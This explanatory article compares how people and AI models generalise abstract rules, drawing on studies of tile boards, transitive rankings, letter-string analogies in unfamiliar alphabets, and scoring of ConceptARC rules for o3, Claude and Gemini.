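In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) used a game in which the player tries to find all the red tiles on a 7 × 7 board while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles follow a rule, such as forming a rectangle, a pyramid or a symmetrical shape. The researchers used eight rules and, for each one, built a matching set of boards without the rule.

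To make a matching set, they trained a network to predict the colour of each tile from all the others. They started with random boards and repeatedly recoloured each tile according to the network's predictions. The resulting boards had similar numbers of red tiles and arrangements of neighbouring tiles, but no rule had generated them. A player who relies on the rule should do worse on these boards, while one who relies on local statistics should do about as well on both kinds.

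The 800 people in the experiment did better on boards that followed a rule than on matching boards that didn't. Networks of four designs, trained separately on each set of boards, did better on average on the matching boards. People beat the main network on the boards for seven of the eight rules but did worse than it on seven of the eight matching sets. People did no better on symmetric boards than on their matching boards, though, and the main network did better on rectangles and crosses than on their matching boards.

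More variety did not fix this, but eight rules may be too few. A network trained on all eight at once did as well or better on the matching boards for seven of them, although it had never seen such boards in training.

The people had no training on the boards, but they already knew what a rectangle or a pyramid was. The networks started without these concepts and learned only from practice games, about two million for the main network. Kumar and colleagues point out that a network generated the matching boards, which may have made them easier for other networks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people and these networks used different methods, but not that the difference is innate.

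### The same statements for people and language models

Language models start with far more knowledge, so they are more comparable to people. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The training statements compared only neighbours in the ranking and always named each pair in the same order. For example, a learner might have to judge whether "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" is true, but never see that pair with Einstein first. The test included reversed statements and comparisons between Americans further apart in the ranking.

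The researchers included test results from the 54 of 72 participants who learned the training statements well enough. These participants got about 90 per cent of the test right when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 86 per cent when it didn't. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 67B learned every training statement perfectly but scored 79 and 73 per cent on the test. The models did no better than chance on reversed statements.

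People did well partly because they reorganised what they learned. More than half of the 54 participants said they had kept a ranked list in mind while learning, although nobody had told them to. Those who used a list were about 10 percentage points more accurate in the test than those who remembered the statements separately, and they answered faster.

The models did better when the training statements were in the prompt, but still not as well as people. When Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1 the ranked list itself, it answered almost perfectly, so it could use the list even though it had not produced one without help. The inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added before fine-tuning helped in much the same way.

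### The same puzzles in unfamiliar symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested models without further training. They used puzzles such as "If a b changes to a c, what does g h change to?", where the expected answer is "g i". They then set the same puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, which they showed to everyone in order. The table gives the share of correct answers from 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine and four models from 2024.

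| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Children did worse than three of the four models on ordinary letters but better than all four on symbols. The children's scores did not drop on the new alphabets, so testing only the familiar alphabet would have been misleading.

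The models' difficulty was partly with the alphabets. In a separate check, some models struggled to say which symbol came two places before or after another. But Claude 3.5 did about equally well on this check in all three alphabets and still got worse at the puzzles, so this difficulty can't explain everything. The models also had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room to write out their reasoning. Newer models that reason at length might do much better.

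### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

People and models can give the same answer for different reasons. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the answer and the rule on puzzles from ConceptARC. This set of 480 grid puzzles is simpler than ARC and focuses on basic ideas such as "inside" or "above". The researchers compared the models' responses with answers that people had given in an earlier study.

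In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by each colour's number, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid, because the colour numbers are arbitrary. In other puzzles, rules of this kind happened to give the right answer. The table shows the rules behind correct answers when the models received the grids as text and could run Python code.

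| Solver | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct answers. Unintended rules, unlike wrong ones, work on all the demonstrations. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is uncertain because some people's rules were too unclear for the researchers to classify. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, though, and 91 per cent of the human rules that could be classified were as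 intended.

A model's stated rule might not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues compared stated rules with the models' answers, and the two matched in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. When they ran some puzzles three times, however, a model's rules fell into the same category every time on only a little over half of the puzzles.

When the models saw the grids as images, by contrast, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Accuracy fell to 29.2 per cent for o3, 6.9 per cent for Claude and 5.8 per cent for Gemini, but o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles, Claude for 14.4 per cent and Gemini for 23.5 per cent. The models often understood what to do but could not produce the right grid, sometimes because they misjudged its size. Accuracy alone therefore overstates how well the models understood the rules with text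 and understates it with images.

The people saw the puzzles as coloured images, not numbers, so they could not use the same shortcuts. Nobody has tested whether they would use them if given the puzzles as text.

Newer models score much higher on ARC puzzles, but a higher score doesn't show whether the rules they use have improved. Beger and colleagues ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the numbers that stand for colours with symbols such as "&" and "#". Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the numbers, but the symbols may also be harder for a language model to read. Beger and colleagues did not score the rules it used in this test.

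### Where people fail to generalise

People also choose the wrong rule. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports that people's errors on ARC puzzles often come from plausible guesses about the rule. People strongly prefer simple rules, which helps when the correct rule is simple but hurts otherwise. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment in which people and rats learned to sort pictures into categories that no simple rule could separate. Both learned the training pictures equally well, but people did much worse on new pictures, while the rats did about as well as before.

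Long practice can also move people away from rules. According to Thalmann and Schulz, people often start with a simple rule, then rely more on remembered examples as they see the same examples repeatedly. Some of the regression and Markov-chain transformers showed a similar shift.

In people, too, practice on one task often doesn't help with another. Many experiments have trained people on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improve a lot on the tests they practise but usually not on others, even very similar ones. A developer who saw this pattern in a model would probably say it had learned only the variants.

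### Finding the right comparison

Much of the apparent difference between people and models depends on which part of a model's training we compare with a person's few minutes in an experiment. An adult arrives with decades of varied experience, and so is more like a language model that has already been trained than like Kumar and colleagues' networks, which started from random weights. Lake and Baroni's network matched people on invented grammars after training on many others, so experience with similar problems can make up for at least some of the difference.

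Fine-tuning may also be the wrong comparison for human study. It makes the given answers more likely, whereas people can compare statements, draw conclusions and remember the conclusions too. Han and McClelland suggest that a closer model of human learning would store past examples, retrieve the relevant ones and reason about them in its prompt. In their experiment, people generalised better than models fine-tuned on the same statements, but this does not show that people would also generalise better than a system that retrieves examples.

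Thalmann and Schulz recommend testing people and AI systems on tasks from several domains that are new to both. Finding such tasks is getting harder as training data grow. It has never been easy with people, because no experimenter knows everything an adult has practised.
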